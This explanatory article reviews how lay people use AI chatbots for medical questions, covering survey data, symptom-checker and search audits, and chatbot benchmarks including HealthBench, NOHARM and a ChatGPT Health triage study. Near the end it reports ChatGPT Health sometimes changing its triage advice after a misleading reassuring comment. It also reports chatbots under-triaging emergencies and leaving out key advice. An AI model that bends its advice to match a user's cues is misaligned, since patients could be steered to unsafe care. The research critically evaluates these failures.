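# Patients Relying on Chatbots for Medical Evidence, and How Far They Can Check the Answers

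## What patients ask chatbots, and what checking an answer involves

An AI chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a product that lets a person converse with a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on very large amounts of text that produces text in reply to text. Many people now ask chatbots medical questions, including about a third of adults in the United States, according to *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a Pew Research Center survey report (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026). Most of these users are lay people, meaning that they have no medical training, so they can't check a doubtful answer against years of practice as a doctor can. They have to trust the answer or find some other way to check it.

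Take one such question. A woman of 61 takes a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol and with it the risk of heart attack and stroke. Her legs have ached for a week. She reads on a forum that statins damage muscles, and that evening she asks a chatbot whether she should stop taking hers. The consultation then runs through six stages:

1. She asks. She puts the problem into words and, mostly without noticing, decides what to leave out. She mentions the statin and the aching legs, but not the antibiotic she started ten days ago.
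2. The chatbot answers, with several paragraphs on statins and muscle pain.
3. It cites sources, perhaps a hospital's web page and a journal article.
4. She interprets the answer. It describes muscle pain as "common", and she has to work out what that means for people on the drug and for herself.
5. She checks, or doesn't. She might open a link, search elsewhere, ask the chatbot if it is sure, or ring a pharmacist. Any such attempt by a lay person to find out whether a medical answer is correct counts here as lay verification.
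6. She acts: she stops the tablets, carries on with them, or asks for an appointment.

An error at one stage can go uncorrected through all the later ones. Some antibiotics, including clarithromycin, raise the level of certain statins in the blood, which increases the risk of muscle damage. An answer that is accurate about statins in general may therefore be wrong for this woman, and she could not tell from its wording.

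### Who asks, and about what

Pew surveyed 3,488 US adults between 22 and 28 June 2026 and listed eight possible reasons for using a chatbot for health. At least one reason applied to 34% of respondents, and nearly all of them said several did.

| Reason for using a chatbot | Share of US adults |
| --- | --- |
| To get health information quickly | 28% |
| To find the cause of symptoms | 25% |
| To get information at little or no cost | 22% |
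| To get information about treatments | 22% |
| To learn more about a doctor's diagnosis | 22% |
| To understand lab results | 20% |
| To ask about something uncomfortable to discuss | 18% |
| To decide whether to see a doctor | 15% |

Together with the 34%, these figures mean that roughly three in four health users have tried to find out what is causing a symptom. This is diagnosis, which is much harder than putting a lab report into plain words.

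Use of chatbots for health falls with age, from 44% of adults under 30 to 40% of those aged 30 to 49, 32% of those aged 50 to 64 and 17% of those 65 and over, the age group that takes the most prescription drugs. It rises with education, from 23% of people with a high-school education or less to 34% of those with some college and 44% of college graduates. It also rises with income, from 28% of people with lower incomes to 33% of those with middle incomes and 48% of those with upper incomes. Kikuchi and colleagues see similar patterns in chatbot use of every kind, so the gaps probably have more to do with who uses chatbots at all than with health.

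About 47% of users call the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, and 5% not very or not at all helpful. These ratings measure satisfaction rather than accuracy, since someone who cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one may well find both helpful.

Worldwide figures come from OpenAI's own analysis of ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) put the number of people asking health and wellness questions at over 230 million a week in January. By July the figure was above 300 million, a rise that Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* also reports. The company's counts don't agree perfectly, since TechRadar's *OpenAI says 40 million people use ChatGPT for healthcare every day* cites an OpenAI report with 200 million weekly health users out of 800 million. The totals also define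 health broadly. According to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026), they include questions about medical bills and denied claims, and 1.6 to 1.9 million questions a week about health insurance. OpenAI's totals don't separate out the people asking something like the statin question.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

An LLM writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. From the question and everything written so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole answer *x* of *n* tokens to a question *q* is the product of those steps:

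P(x | q) = P(x₁ | q) × P(x₂ | q, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | q, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The probability a language model assigns to a sentence doesn't measure whether the sentence is true. True statements are often probable, because the training text repeats them and because developers train the model further on answers that people rated as good. But the process that produces a correct sentence about statins can also produce a hallucination, which is a false statement or invented source presented as fact. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which catches some mistakes, but they generate that reasoning by the same token-by-token process.

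Fluent wording is not a sign that a chatbot's answer is accurate. When a person uses medical language easily and precisely, that is fairly good evidence of training, because the skill takes years to acquire. An LLM picks up the style from its training text and uses it whether its answer is right or wrong. *Generative AI in consumer health* warns that chatbots trained without clinical oversight may also respond to symptoms with too much confidence and never recommend a follow-up.

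With retrieval, the chatbot looks up documents, often on the web, before or while it answers. It turns the question into search terms, fetches some pages, gives the model passages from them, and writes an answer with links. The woman with the statin now has sources to open, and her answer can draw on material newer than the model's training. However, the search may find the wrong pages, the model may summarise a page incorrectly, and a linked page may not support the sentence beside the link.

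OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe a change on 7 October 2026 that lets ChatGPT begin an answer while it is still using tools and add findings as they arrive. A patient may therefore read the opening lines, and perhaps make up her mind, before ChatGPT has finished looking things up. Since that release, free and paying users have also received their standard answers from different models, so two patients who ask the same question may get replies of different quality.

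### Reading the answer

How she interprets the text depends on her health literacy, which is her ability to find, understand, judge and use health information. Nutbeam (2000) divided health literacy into three levels in *Health literacy as a public health goal*, and Belfast Healthy Cities defines them as follows. Functional health literacy is the basic reading, writing and number skills a person needs to manage in a health setting. Interactive health literacy adds social skills and the ability to draw meaning from different kinds of communication and apply it as circumstances change. Critical health literacy is the ability to analyse information and use it to gain more control over one's life.

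In the statin case, the woman needs functional literacy to read the answer and understand a phrase like "up to 1 in 10 people". Interactive literacy helps her describe the ache usefully, ask a follow-up question and notice that a new antibiotic might matter. She uses critical literacy to ask who is behind the forum post, how anyone could know that the drug caused the pain, and whether the cited article is about people like her.

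Chatbots help most with the functional level of health literacy. A patient can ask for shorter sentences, another language or an explanation of "myopathy" as often as she likes. Chatbots may make the critical level harder, because their answers lack some of the clues readers use to judge a web page, such as a named author and a date. People with long-term conditions such as diabetes and heart disease have more to ask about, and Belfast Healthy Cities notes that they are also more likely to have limited health literacy.

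In their review of the field, Nutbeam and Lloyd want future research to help people develop transferable skills in understanding, analysing and applying health information. That seems the right target, because a patient's later questions may be about different drugs. *Critical AI Health Literacy as Liberation Technology*, a National Academy of Medicine commentary from December 2025, proposes a version of the critical skill for patients who use AI.

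### Three things a patient may want to verify

"Is this answer correct?" bundles together three questions, and they need different kinds of checking.

The easiest thing for a lay person to check is whether a statement is true in general. For example, the leaflet in a box of statins is enough to confirm that they can cause muscle pain.

Another question is how strong the evidence is. The original forum post is a testimonial from one person who had muscle pain after taking a statin. It cannot show what would have happened without the drug, and many people on dummy pills in trials also report muscle pain. People who feel fine on statins also tend not to post about it. A trial that randomly assigns people to the drug or a dummy pill provides the missing comparison, but a single trial can still mislead by chance. Suppose the true rate of muscle pain is 5% on the dummy pill and 6% on the drug.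 With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on that one-point difference is about two points either way, so the trial could easily show no effect, or even less pain on the drug.

A systematic review deals with this by gathering all the relevant studies. Reviewers fix the question in advance, search by a published method, judge the quality of each study and, where the results allow, pool the numbers. Pooling sixteen trials like the one above divides the margin of error by four, the square root of sixteen. That brings it down to half a point, which is small enough for the difference to show. This is why systematic reviews usually rank above single studies, and single studies above testimonials. But pooling reduces chance error, not bias, so a review of sixteen badly run trials may deserve less trust than one large, careful trial.

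The patient also has to work out whether the answer applies to her, and reading about statins can't settle that because studies describe groups. Suppose a statin cuts the ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke by a quarter. For a woman who starts with a 20% risk, it falls to 15%, so stopping the drug gives up a benefit that reaches five in every hundred women like her. For a woman who starts at 4%, the risk falls to 3%, and the benefit reaches one in a hundred. The sensible decision may differ for these two women even though the evidence is the same. It depends on whether the patient has already had a heart attack, what dose she takes, what else she takes, how well her kidneys and thyroid work, and whether she spent last weekend digging a garden. Journal articles don't contain these facts. Her doctor knows some of them, but she alone knows the others.

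### Products that draw on the patient's own records

Technology companies have started to build products that give chatbots those missing facts. On 7 January 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a separate space inside ChatGPT where users could connect US medical records, Apple Health and apps such as MyFitnessPal. OpenAI first gave access to a small group from a waiting list and excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The announcement described the product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", but a quarter of US adults use chatbots to find the cause of their symptoms.

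Among early testers with access to the separate space, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside it, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). That figure does not cover the 300 million weekly users. Health questions tended to come up during other tasks, such as planning a meal. So OpenAI removed the separation when it opened the feature to US adults on free and paid plans on 23 July 2026, although it had promised in January that health information would never flow into a user's other chats. Since July, ChatGPT has been able to use connected records in any conversation. By default it asks permission each time, but users can turn these prompts off.

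On 28 September OpenAI added explanations of any chart, metric or record that a user selects. In mid-November Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms* (2026) gave no release date for users outside the United States. The Android version had arrived by 24 November, according to Schwartz's *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android* (2026). Faisal's *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android* (2026) reports that the feature now extends to Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, which can use health data to offer reminders and suggestions, so a consultation may begin without the patient asking anything.

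For the woman with the statin, a connected record might supply the antibiotic she forgot to mention, but it might also mislead. OpenAI warns that connected information may be incomplete or out of date, such as a medication list that still includes a drug the patient has stopped taking. It tells users to check important details against the original source and encourages them to discuss medical decisions with their healthcare provider. The user therefore has to check her own record as well as the answer. Many people will not connect a record at all. In Pew's survey, 26% of the health users were not too comfortable, or not at all comfortable, with sharing personal health information with a chatbot.

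### From an answer to a decision

Her question about the tablets is also a question about urgency. Triage means deciding how urgently a person needs care and where, and the resulting course of action is called the disposition. For a mild ache, a reasonable disposition might be to call the pharmacist or doctor in the morning. Severe pain or weakness with dark urine can mean that muscle is breaking down, and that calls for emergency care the same night.

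Patients often can't check a chatbot's answer with a professional at the time they ask, and some go no further than the chatbot. Seven in ten health conversations in ChatGPT happen outside normal clinic hours, according to OpenAI figures reported by Axios. This doesn't show that people turn to chatbots because clinics are closed, since conversations spread evenly over the day would give about the same figure. A clinic open from nine to five on weekdays is closed for 76% of the week, and for 64% of the waking hours of someone who sleeps eight hours a night.

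A chatbot can advise more urgent care than a patient needs (over-triage) or less (under-triage). The first could send her to an emergency department with a strained calf, and the second could keep her at home while her kidneys fail.

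## How well people did with search engines and symptom checkers

Someone who can't reach a doctor in the evening can turn to a search engine, their own judgement, or a symptom checker instead of a chatbot. A symptom checker is a website or app that asks fixed questions and returns possible conditions or advice on where to seek care. A chatbot is worth using only if it works better than these alternatives. *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians* (Levine and Mehrotra, 2021) cites older Pew figures in which almost two-thirds of US adults look up health information online in a given year, and roughly a third have searched for a diagnosis. About a third now use chatbots for health.

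### From a symptom to a list of web pages

A search engine matches the words of a query to web pages and ranks the pages by signals such as links from other sites. It doesn't work out how likely each disease is. That calculation uses Bayes' rule:

P(disease | symptom) = P(symptom | disease) × P(disease) / P(symptom)

Suppose 1 person in 10,000 has a brain tumour, half of those people have headaches, and 1 person in 5 has a headache in any given week. The chance that someone with a headache has a tumour is then 0.5 × 0.0001 / 0.2, or 1 in 4,000. But a page about brain tumours matches the word "headache" well, however rare the tumours are.

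*Cyberchondria*, a study by the Microsoft researchers White and Horvitz, measured how far search results differed from a sensible assessment of the risks. For each of three common symptoms, the researchers chose two harmless causes and one serious one. They then counted how often pages mentioned each cause alongside the symptom in a sample of 40 million web pages, in the top ten results from Microsoft's search engine, and in the top ten from a specialised health site.

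| Symptom and serious cause | Web sample | Search engine | Health site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Headache: brain tumour | 3% | 26% | 0% |
| Muscle twitches: ALS, a fatal nerve disease | 7% | 50% | 0% |
| Chest pain: heart attack | 15% | 37% | 10% |

These percentages are each cause's share of all mentions of the three causes. A worried reader could easily mistake them for a person's chance of having the disease. In a later paper, White and Horvitz (2009) warned that people may treat the order of search results as a diagnosis.

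White and Horvitz used "cyberchondria" to mean the "unfounded escalation of concerns about common symptomatology" that follows from reading search results. They analysed the search logs of consenting users and surveyed 515 people, who were Microsoft employees according to Search Engine Land's *Cyberchondria*. Some users began by searching for an ordinary symptom and moved on to serious, rare illnesses. This escalation depended on how much medical content they viewed, whether the pages used alarming terms, and how prone the user was to expect the worst. Some users searched for the same illness again in later sessions, even in the middle of other tasks. In *Predicting Escalations of Medical Queries Based on Web Page Structure and Content* (2010), White and Horvitz built classifiers that predict whether a user's searches will escalate, based on the page the user has just opened.

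Search logs show what people type but not why. Someone who looks up ALS after a week of twitching may be frightened, curious or asking about a relative. White and Horvitz acknowledged this and broadened their definition to include heightened interest in serious illness, which is much weaker than anxiety.

Studies that asked people how they felt found less cause for concern. Levine and Mehrotra's participants rated their anxiety at 3.3 out of 5 both before and after searching. Levine and Mehrotra also cite a 2019 trial by Martin and colleagues, in which searching did not make patients in an emergency waiting room more anxious, and a 2018 review by Wang and colleagues that found mixed results in observational studies. But an average can barely change even if a small group becomes much more anxious. White and Horvitz put hypochondria at 1–5% of the population, and if 3% of searchers became two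 points more anxious, the average would rise by only 0.06. So searching probably doesn't frighten most people, but these averages can't show how it affects those already prone to health anxiety.

### How a symptom checker works

With a symptom checker, the developer chooses the questions. Some developers write rules, for example that anyone reporting severe chest pain with breathlessness is immediately advised to call an ambulance. Others use Bayesian networks, which apply the calculation above to many diseases and symptoms at once. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025) found in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* that some tools were based on established triage guidelines, but most studies included little information about how the tools worked.

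*Evaluating the diagnostic and triage performance of digital and online symptom checkers* audited eight tools on heart-attack cases. One tool asked an average of 42.7 questions per case, each to be answered "yes", "no" or "I don't know", and returned up to five diagnoses. All eight carried disclaimers that they were not designed to provide diagnosis or advice.

Unlike a search engine, a symptom checker can account for how rare a disease is, but it can use only the facts its developers thought to ask for. If no question covers new medicines, the woman taking a statin has nowhere to mention her antibiotic. Developers also tend to make symptom checkers cautious, which protects people with serious illnesses but sends many others to a doctor unnecessarily.

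### What the audits found

In *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage*, Semigran, Linder and colleagues (2015) tested 23 free symptom checkers on 45 vignettes (written descriptions of patients). Fifteen described emergencies, such as a blood clot in the lung, 15 called for an ordinary medical visit, and 15 needed only self-care.

The tools put the right diagnosis first in 34% of 770 runs and somewhere in their top 20 in 58%. Their triage advice was right in 57% of 532 runs. It was right in 80% of runs for emergencies, 55% for ordinary visits and 33% for self-care. Individual tools scored between 33% and 78% on triage. A tool that gave everyone the same advice would also have scored 33%, because the three groups were the same size.

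Doctors did much better than symptom checkers on diagnosis. *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services* (Chambers and colleagues, 2019) reports that doctors put the right answer first 72.1% of the time when Semigran's group gave them vignettes. Medical Xpress' *How accurate are symptom checkers?* (2015) described the tools more favorably, as roughly equal to telephone triage lines and better than a general web search. The audit tested only symptom checkers, so that comparison relies on other studies.

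The tools had not improved five years later. Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues (2022), in *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, tested 22 tools on the same 45 vignettes and found a median triage accuracy of 55.8%, compared with 59.1% in 2015. The newer tools also gave less cautious advice and missed more than 40% of the emergencies.

Wallace, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools*, reviewed ten studies covering 48 tools. Across the studies, the tools listed the right diagnosis first in an average of 19% to 37.9% of cases, and their average triage accuracy ranged from 48.8% to 90.1%. Results for a single tool varied even more. WebMD's symptom checker listed the right diagnosis first in 3% of hepatitis C cases in one study and 53% of general cases in another, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing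 which cases were tested.

The 90.1% figure is somewhat doubtful. It comes from a 2020 study by Gilbert and colleagues, for which Kopka and colleagues' review gives an average triage accuracy of 25.9%. Gilbert's team used six levels of urgency, which makes an exact match hard, and also scored whether the advice was safe, which is an easier standard to meet. Wallace and colleagues probably used the safety score.

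### Lay people on their own

None of this shows whether patients would have done better without the tools. Kopka and colleagues therefore compared the results of 19 studies of triage by symptom checkers, LLMs and lay people. Individual symptom checkers scored from 11.5% to 90.0%, LLMs from 57.8% to 76.0%, and lay people from 47.3% to 62.4%. The range for lay people looks narrow partly because it is a range of group averages, as no study reported individual scores.

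| What the case needed | Symptom checkers | LLMs | Lay people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency care | 74.5% | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| A doctor, but not an emergency | 69.7% | 94.1% | 70.8% |
| Self-care | 42.1% | 10.8% | 35.6% |

Lay people recognised emergencies about as well as the software did. They had far more trouble telling when they could safely stay at home, and GPT-4 and other LLMs of the time were no help with this because they recommended that nearly everyone see a doctor.

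A good symptom checker can help people decide whether and how urgently to seek care. In a randomised trial with 600 adults in Germany, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025, *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*) showed about half the participants results from Ada, one of the better tools. Their triage accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5%, mostly because they recognised more self-care cases (36.9%, up from 13.1%). The other half saw advice from ChatGPT, and their accuracy did not improve. Even with Ada, of the 170 people who started with a wrong answer and then saw correct advice, only 63 changed to the right one.

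Levine and Mehrotra ran the corresponding experiment for web search with 5,000 US adults. Each person read one of 48 vignettes and imagined that it described a close family member. They named up to three possible diagnoses and chose a level of urgency, then searched the internet however they liked, for 12 minutes on average, and answered again.

The share of people with the right diagnosis among their three guesses rose from 49.8% to 54.0%. Triage accuracy was essentially unchanged, going from 74.5% to 74.1%. Triage counted as correct if the person chose correctly between care within a day and something less urgent. With only two options, random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the 74% isn't comparable to the 57% from Semigran's test, which had three options.

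Most people kept their first answer after searching (85% for diagnosis and 87% for triage). Among those who changed their diagnosis, 478 went from wrong to right and 268 from right to wrong. For triage, 311 switched to the right answer and 329 switched away from it. Levine and Mehrotra suggest that people may search for support for what they already think. The study had no comparison group that reconsidered without searching, so part of the small gain in diagnosis may have come from thinking for longer.

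### Why diagnosis and triage come apart

Before they searched, Levine and Mehrotra's participants named the right diagnosis in only 40.4% of emergencies but chose the right urgency in 87.0%. That makes sense, because the two tasks depend on different things. Diagnosis asks for the most likely cause, while triage also has to allow for an unlikely cause that would be disastrous to miss. Going to an emergency department is worthwhile when

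p × H > C

where *p* is the chance of the dangerous condition, *H* the harm from delay and *C* the cost of a wasted trip. Take a man with chest pain who has a 70% chance of a strained muscle and a 5% chance of a heart attack. If a missed heart attack is 100 times as bad as a wasted trip, then *p* × *H* is five times *C*, and he should go, although the best single diagnosis is still a strained muscle.

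People can also get the diagnosis right and the triage wrong, as when someone recognises a cold but books a needless appointment. Ito and colleagues (2023), in *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4*, found that GPT-4 diagnosed 44 of 45 vignettes correctly, but its triage scores in Kopka and colleagues' review range only from 66.7% to 76.0%. Triage is usually more useful to a lay person than diagnosis, since many diagnoses need a blood test or a scan anyway.

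### What vignettes leave out

Nearly all these numbers come from vignettes, which can make the task too easy because a clinician has already picked out the facts that matter and put them into medical language. One of Semigran's vignettes even includes the findings of an eye examination, which no patient could supply at home. Real patients start with a vaguer complaint. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) calls the distance between that first complaint and a usable description of the problem the preformulation gap. In one of its cases, the patient suspects food poisoning and only later mentions a skipped insulin injection. LLMs may have a further advantage on vignettes, because old ones and their answers could be in the training text.

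Vignettes can also make the task too hard. A few lines of text don't contain the answers to a symptom checker's follow-up questions, and a reader can't feel how bad the pain is. To get closer to real use, in *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024) collected 45 Reddit posts asking for medical advice and had two doctors agree on the right triage level for each. Twelve symptom checkers scored 67.8% on these posts and 48.9% on Semigran's older vignettes, while five LLMs scored 67.6% and 57.8%. Lay people's scores barely differed, at 62.4% and 60.9%.

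Much of that improvement may come from the mix of cases. The published percentages imply that the Reddit set had two emergencies, 30 cases for an ordinary doctor's visit and 13 for self-care. A tool that advised everyone to see a doctor would have scored 67% (30 out of 45) on this set, almost exactly what the LLMs achieved, and 33% on Semigran's. The Reddit set also has far too few emergencies to show whether a tool is safe.

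Another weakness is that doctors don't always agree on the correct answers to the vignettes. Imperial College London's *Clinical vignettes in benchmarking the performance of online symptom checkers* describes how opinions varied significantly between panels of doctors given the same set of vignettes. Studies of real patients avoid some of these problems, but many recruit in clinics and emergency departments, where people have already decided to seek care.

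Most of these scores are now out of date. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) put the diagnostic accuracy of traditional symptom checkers at 20–40%. They tested five versions of an LLM-based replacement on 13,917 Fitbit users who described their own symptoms. Among the 1,228 who reported a clinician's diagnosis, the system's top five diagnoses included it 77.7% of the time. The four versions that interviewed the user before settling on an answer were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that let the user lead, as most consumer chatbots do by default.

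## How accurate chatbots are when tested without patients

Breda and colleagues could compare their system's diagnoses with ones that users had received from clinicians, but most tests of chatbots involve no patients. Researchers submit a question, collect the reply and score it. The four main methods are exam questions, conversations scored against doctors' checklists, clinical cases scored for the harm an answer could cause, and audits of replies to questions like those the public asks. The results range from near-perfect to half wrong, largely because researchers count different things as errors in each method.

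### Exam questions and checklists

A medical licensing exam question gives candidates all the information they need to answer it. One describes a 46-year-old woman with double vision, weight loss, a fast pulse and an enlarged thyroid gland, and lists possible causes, only one of which is right. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) compares it with questions that people type into search engines, such as "How do you fix numbness?" and "Why is my stomach swollen and hard?" A doctor would have to ask several more questions before answering either.

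LLMs now score so high on tests of medical knowledge that the results barely distinguish one model from another, according to Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) in *First, do NOHARM*. A high score shows that a model has a great deal of medical knowledge and can apply it to a tidy case. Even that should be treated with some caution, since Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models scored well on questions about medical images without access to the images. An exam can't show whether a model would detect that a question leaves out something important, and exam scores are a poor guide to how people fare when they use a chatbot themselves.

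HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, comes closer to ordinary use. It contains 5,000 invented conversations about health. For each one, doctors wrote a list of things that a reply should or shouldn't contain and attached points to each item. An LLM then reads the reply and decides which items it meets. The score for a conversation is

score = (points earned − penalties) / (sum of all positive points)

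Suppose the list for the woman with aching legs gives 8 points for asking what other medicines she takes, 6 for warning her about dark urine and severe weakness, 4 for advising her to speak to a doctor or pharmacist before stopping the statin, and 2 for explaining that muscle pain has many causes. A reply that does everything except ask about her other medicines scores 12 of 20 points, or 60%, even though it misses the antibiotic, which matters most in her case.

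In OpenAI's own launch results, GPT-4o scored 32% and o3, then the company's strongest model, scored 60%. The checklists evidently include more than a good reply normally contains, so o3's score does not mean its answers were 40% wrong. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to grade the benchmark's "ideal" answers to 1,281 of the conversations. In 77% of cases, the ideal answer met fewer than three-quarters of the doctors' positive criteria.

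Draelos and colleagues also object that HealthBench penalises an unsafe statement only if a doctor thought to list it for that conversation, and that the number of ways to give bad medical advice is practically unlimited.

### Scoring advice for the harm it could do

NOHARM, the test that Wu and colleagues built, measures what could happen if someone followed a chatbot's advice exactly. Its questions, like most vignettes, describe the problem in a clinician's words rather than a patient's. They come from Stanford, where a primary care doctor who is unsure about a patient can send a written question to a specialist, who replies after reading the patient's record. Wu and colleagues chose 100 of these exchanges from a set of 4,356 from 2023 and 2024, taking ten from each of ten specialties, and changed incidental details so that nobody could identify the patients.

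A panel of 29 board-certified doctors, 23 of them specialists, judged 4,249 actions that someone might recommend in these cases, such as ordering a particular blood test or starting a particular drug. Three doctors rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means that a good answer should include the action, and 3 or less means that it shouldn't. A 1 means that taking the action risks severe harm, as the World Health Organization defines it, and a 9 means that leaving it out does. A chatbot makes a severe error if it recommends an action that all three doctors rated 1 or leaves out one that all three rated 9.

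The latest version covers 20 recent LLMs and four retrieval tools made for clinicians, with most of the testing done in May and June 2026. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases had a potential for severe harm. The clinicians' tools had the lowest rates, so the rate for a member of the public using a general chatbot is probably higher than 2.9%. Giving no advice would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. Every system had a lower rate than that, although the worst system's was only about a third lower.

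In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to the immunotherapy drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. The grader found no errors in this answer. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended giving the next infusion more slowly, with drugs to dampen a reaction.

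Omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors, so harmful recommendations of that kind were the exception. Patients can't find an omission by looking up the statements in an answer. If a reply never mentioned antibiotics, the woman on the statin would be no safer for verifying every line of it.

Some of these omissions are less alarming than they sound. The automated grader was strict and often counted an action as missing if the reply implied it without stating it. Many of the gaps concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model may not treat as part of the question. The general-purpose models also did better when told to be complete, but patients can hardly be expected to know that. The cases had already puzzled a doctor, so the rates shouldn't be applied to simpler questions, such as those about a cold.

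Doctors also left out useful advice. In a randomised study, Wu and colleagues gave 101 generalist doctors cases from the benchmark. Those with AI help wrote better plans than those with only conventional resources, but they often omitted suitable recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them, and they scored below many of the AI systems working alone.

### Audits of answers to the public's questions

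Draelos and colleagues put 222 questions to four publicly available chatbots, almost all between September and December 2024. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, although 15 of the Llama answers came from version 3.0. People commonly enter these questions into search engines, and they cover general medicine, women's health and children's health. The researchers pasted in each question with nothing added. A doctor marked all four replies to each question without knowing which chatbot had produced which.

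Claude gave the fewest problematic answers (21.6%) and Llama the most (43.2%). An answer was problematic if it fell below the standard of a written reply from a board-certified doctor, for instance because it was confusing or failed to ask a necessary question. Unsafe answers, a narrower category that could hurt someone who acted on them, ranged from 5% for Claude (about 11 of 222 replies) to 13% for GPT-4o and Llama (about 29 each). The instructions to the doctors gave one example of an unsafe answer, advising salty broth during an illness, which could harm a week-old baby.

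Draelos and colleagues describe their study as red-teaming, which means deliberately looking for a system's failures, but its questions contain no traps. However, they kept only requests for advice and dropped requests for knowledge, such as whether an adult can catch hand-foot-and-mouth disease from a child, because acting on advice is riskier. The rates would therefore probably be lower across everything people ask. Only one doctor marked each question, so nobody knows how often a second would have disagreed.

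The five-chatbot audit was designed to provoke errors. Nicholas Tiller of Harbor-UCLA Medical Center and colleagues published it in BMJ Open in April 2026, but they had collected the answers in February 2025. They asked the versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok then available ten questions on each of five topics (cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance), according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. Of the resulting 250 answers, two experts rated 30% somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, according to HealthDay (2026). Those percentages equal 75 and 49 answers.

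The publisher's press release, BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, presents these as failures on clear questions with evidence-based answers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the team used an adversarial method meant to put "strain" on the models, and that the chatbots did better on closed questions than on open-ended ones. So the one-in-five figure applies to difficult questions on subjects full of misinformation. The odds should be better for a question about treating a sprained ankle, though perhaps not for one about an unproven stem-cell clinic.

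Both audits were published long after developers had replaced the models tested. They are good evidence that popular chatbots gave unsafe answers to ordinary questions in late 2024 and early 2025, but they don't show how often current chatbots do so.

### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

The most contested result comes from a test of a newer product, ChatGPT Health, on a single decision, how urgently to seek care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the product from 9 to 11 January 2026, within days of its launch, when it ran on a small version of GPT-5. OpenAI had developed the product alongside HealthBench, which includes emergency triage, so an outside test was valuable.

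The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions: one with only symptoms and history, and one that added results such as blood tests and vital signs. They then varied the patient's race and sex, whether the message included a misleading comment such as a friend's reassurance, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care such as a lack of transport. This made 16 variants of each of the 60 versions, which gave 960 replies. They instructed ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for a doctor's visit in the next few weeks, C for a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and D for the emergency department now. It had to choose even if it would normally have asked a question first.

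For the half of the vignettes with a single correct letter, ChatGPT Health was right in 93.0% of replies for B and 76.9% for C, but only 35.2% for A and 48.4% for D. Its mistakes on the A cases mostly meant an unnecessary appointment, and it never recommended an emergency department for them. It over-triaged 95.3% of the A cases when they gave only symptoms, compared with 34.4% when they included test results. Most people at home have no test results, so they would be in the symptoms-only group.

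Headlines focused on the emergencies, for which ChatGPT Health chose a letter that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 replies (51.6%). The replies came from four vignettes describing two patients. One was a 36-year-old whose asthma attack had only partly improved after four uses of a rescue inhaler. The other was a 23-year-old with early diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. The 51.6% mostly reflects small variations on the asthma case, which accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In a separate set of 128 replies about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, ChatGPT Health missed none. The miss rate across both sets is 17%.

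The result is still worrying. In the version with test results, ChatGPT Health identified the carbon dioxide building up in the patient's blood as an early sign of poor breathing, but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

The odds ratio of 11.7 for misleading comments is easier to misread. It comes from the other half of the vignettes, where doctors considered either of two neighbouring letters acceptable. ChatGPT Health changed its recommendation in 8 of 240 replies without a comment and in 32 of 240 with one, a rise from 3.3% to 13.3%. Odds are the number of times something happens divided by the number of times it doesn't, so the plain odds ratio is

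(32 / 208) / (8 / 232) ≈ 4.5

The published figure of 11.7 comes from a statistical model that compares variants of the same vignette, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.7 to 36.6. Of the 32 changed recommendations, 30 stayed within the range that the doctors accepted. Only about half of all the changes (21 of 40) were to less urgent care. For vignettes with one correct answer of C or D, the supplementary tables to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* give an under-triage rate of 17.9% without a comment and 13.4% with one. The study doesn't show that a relative who plays down the symptoms can stop ChatGPT Health from recognising a clear emergency.

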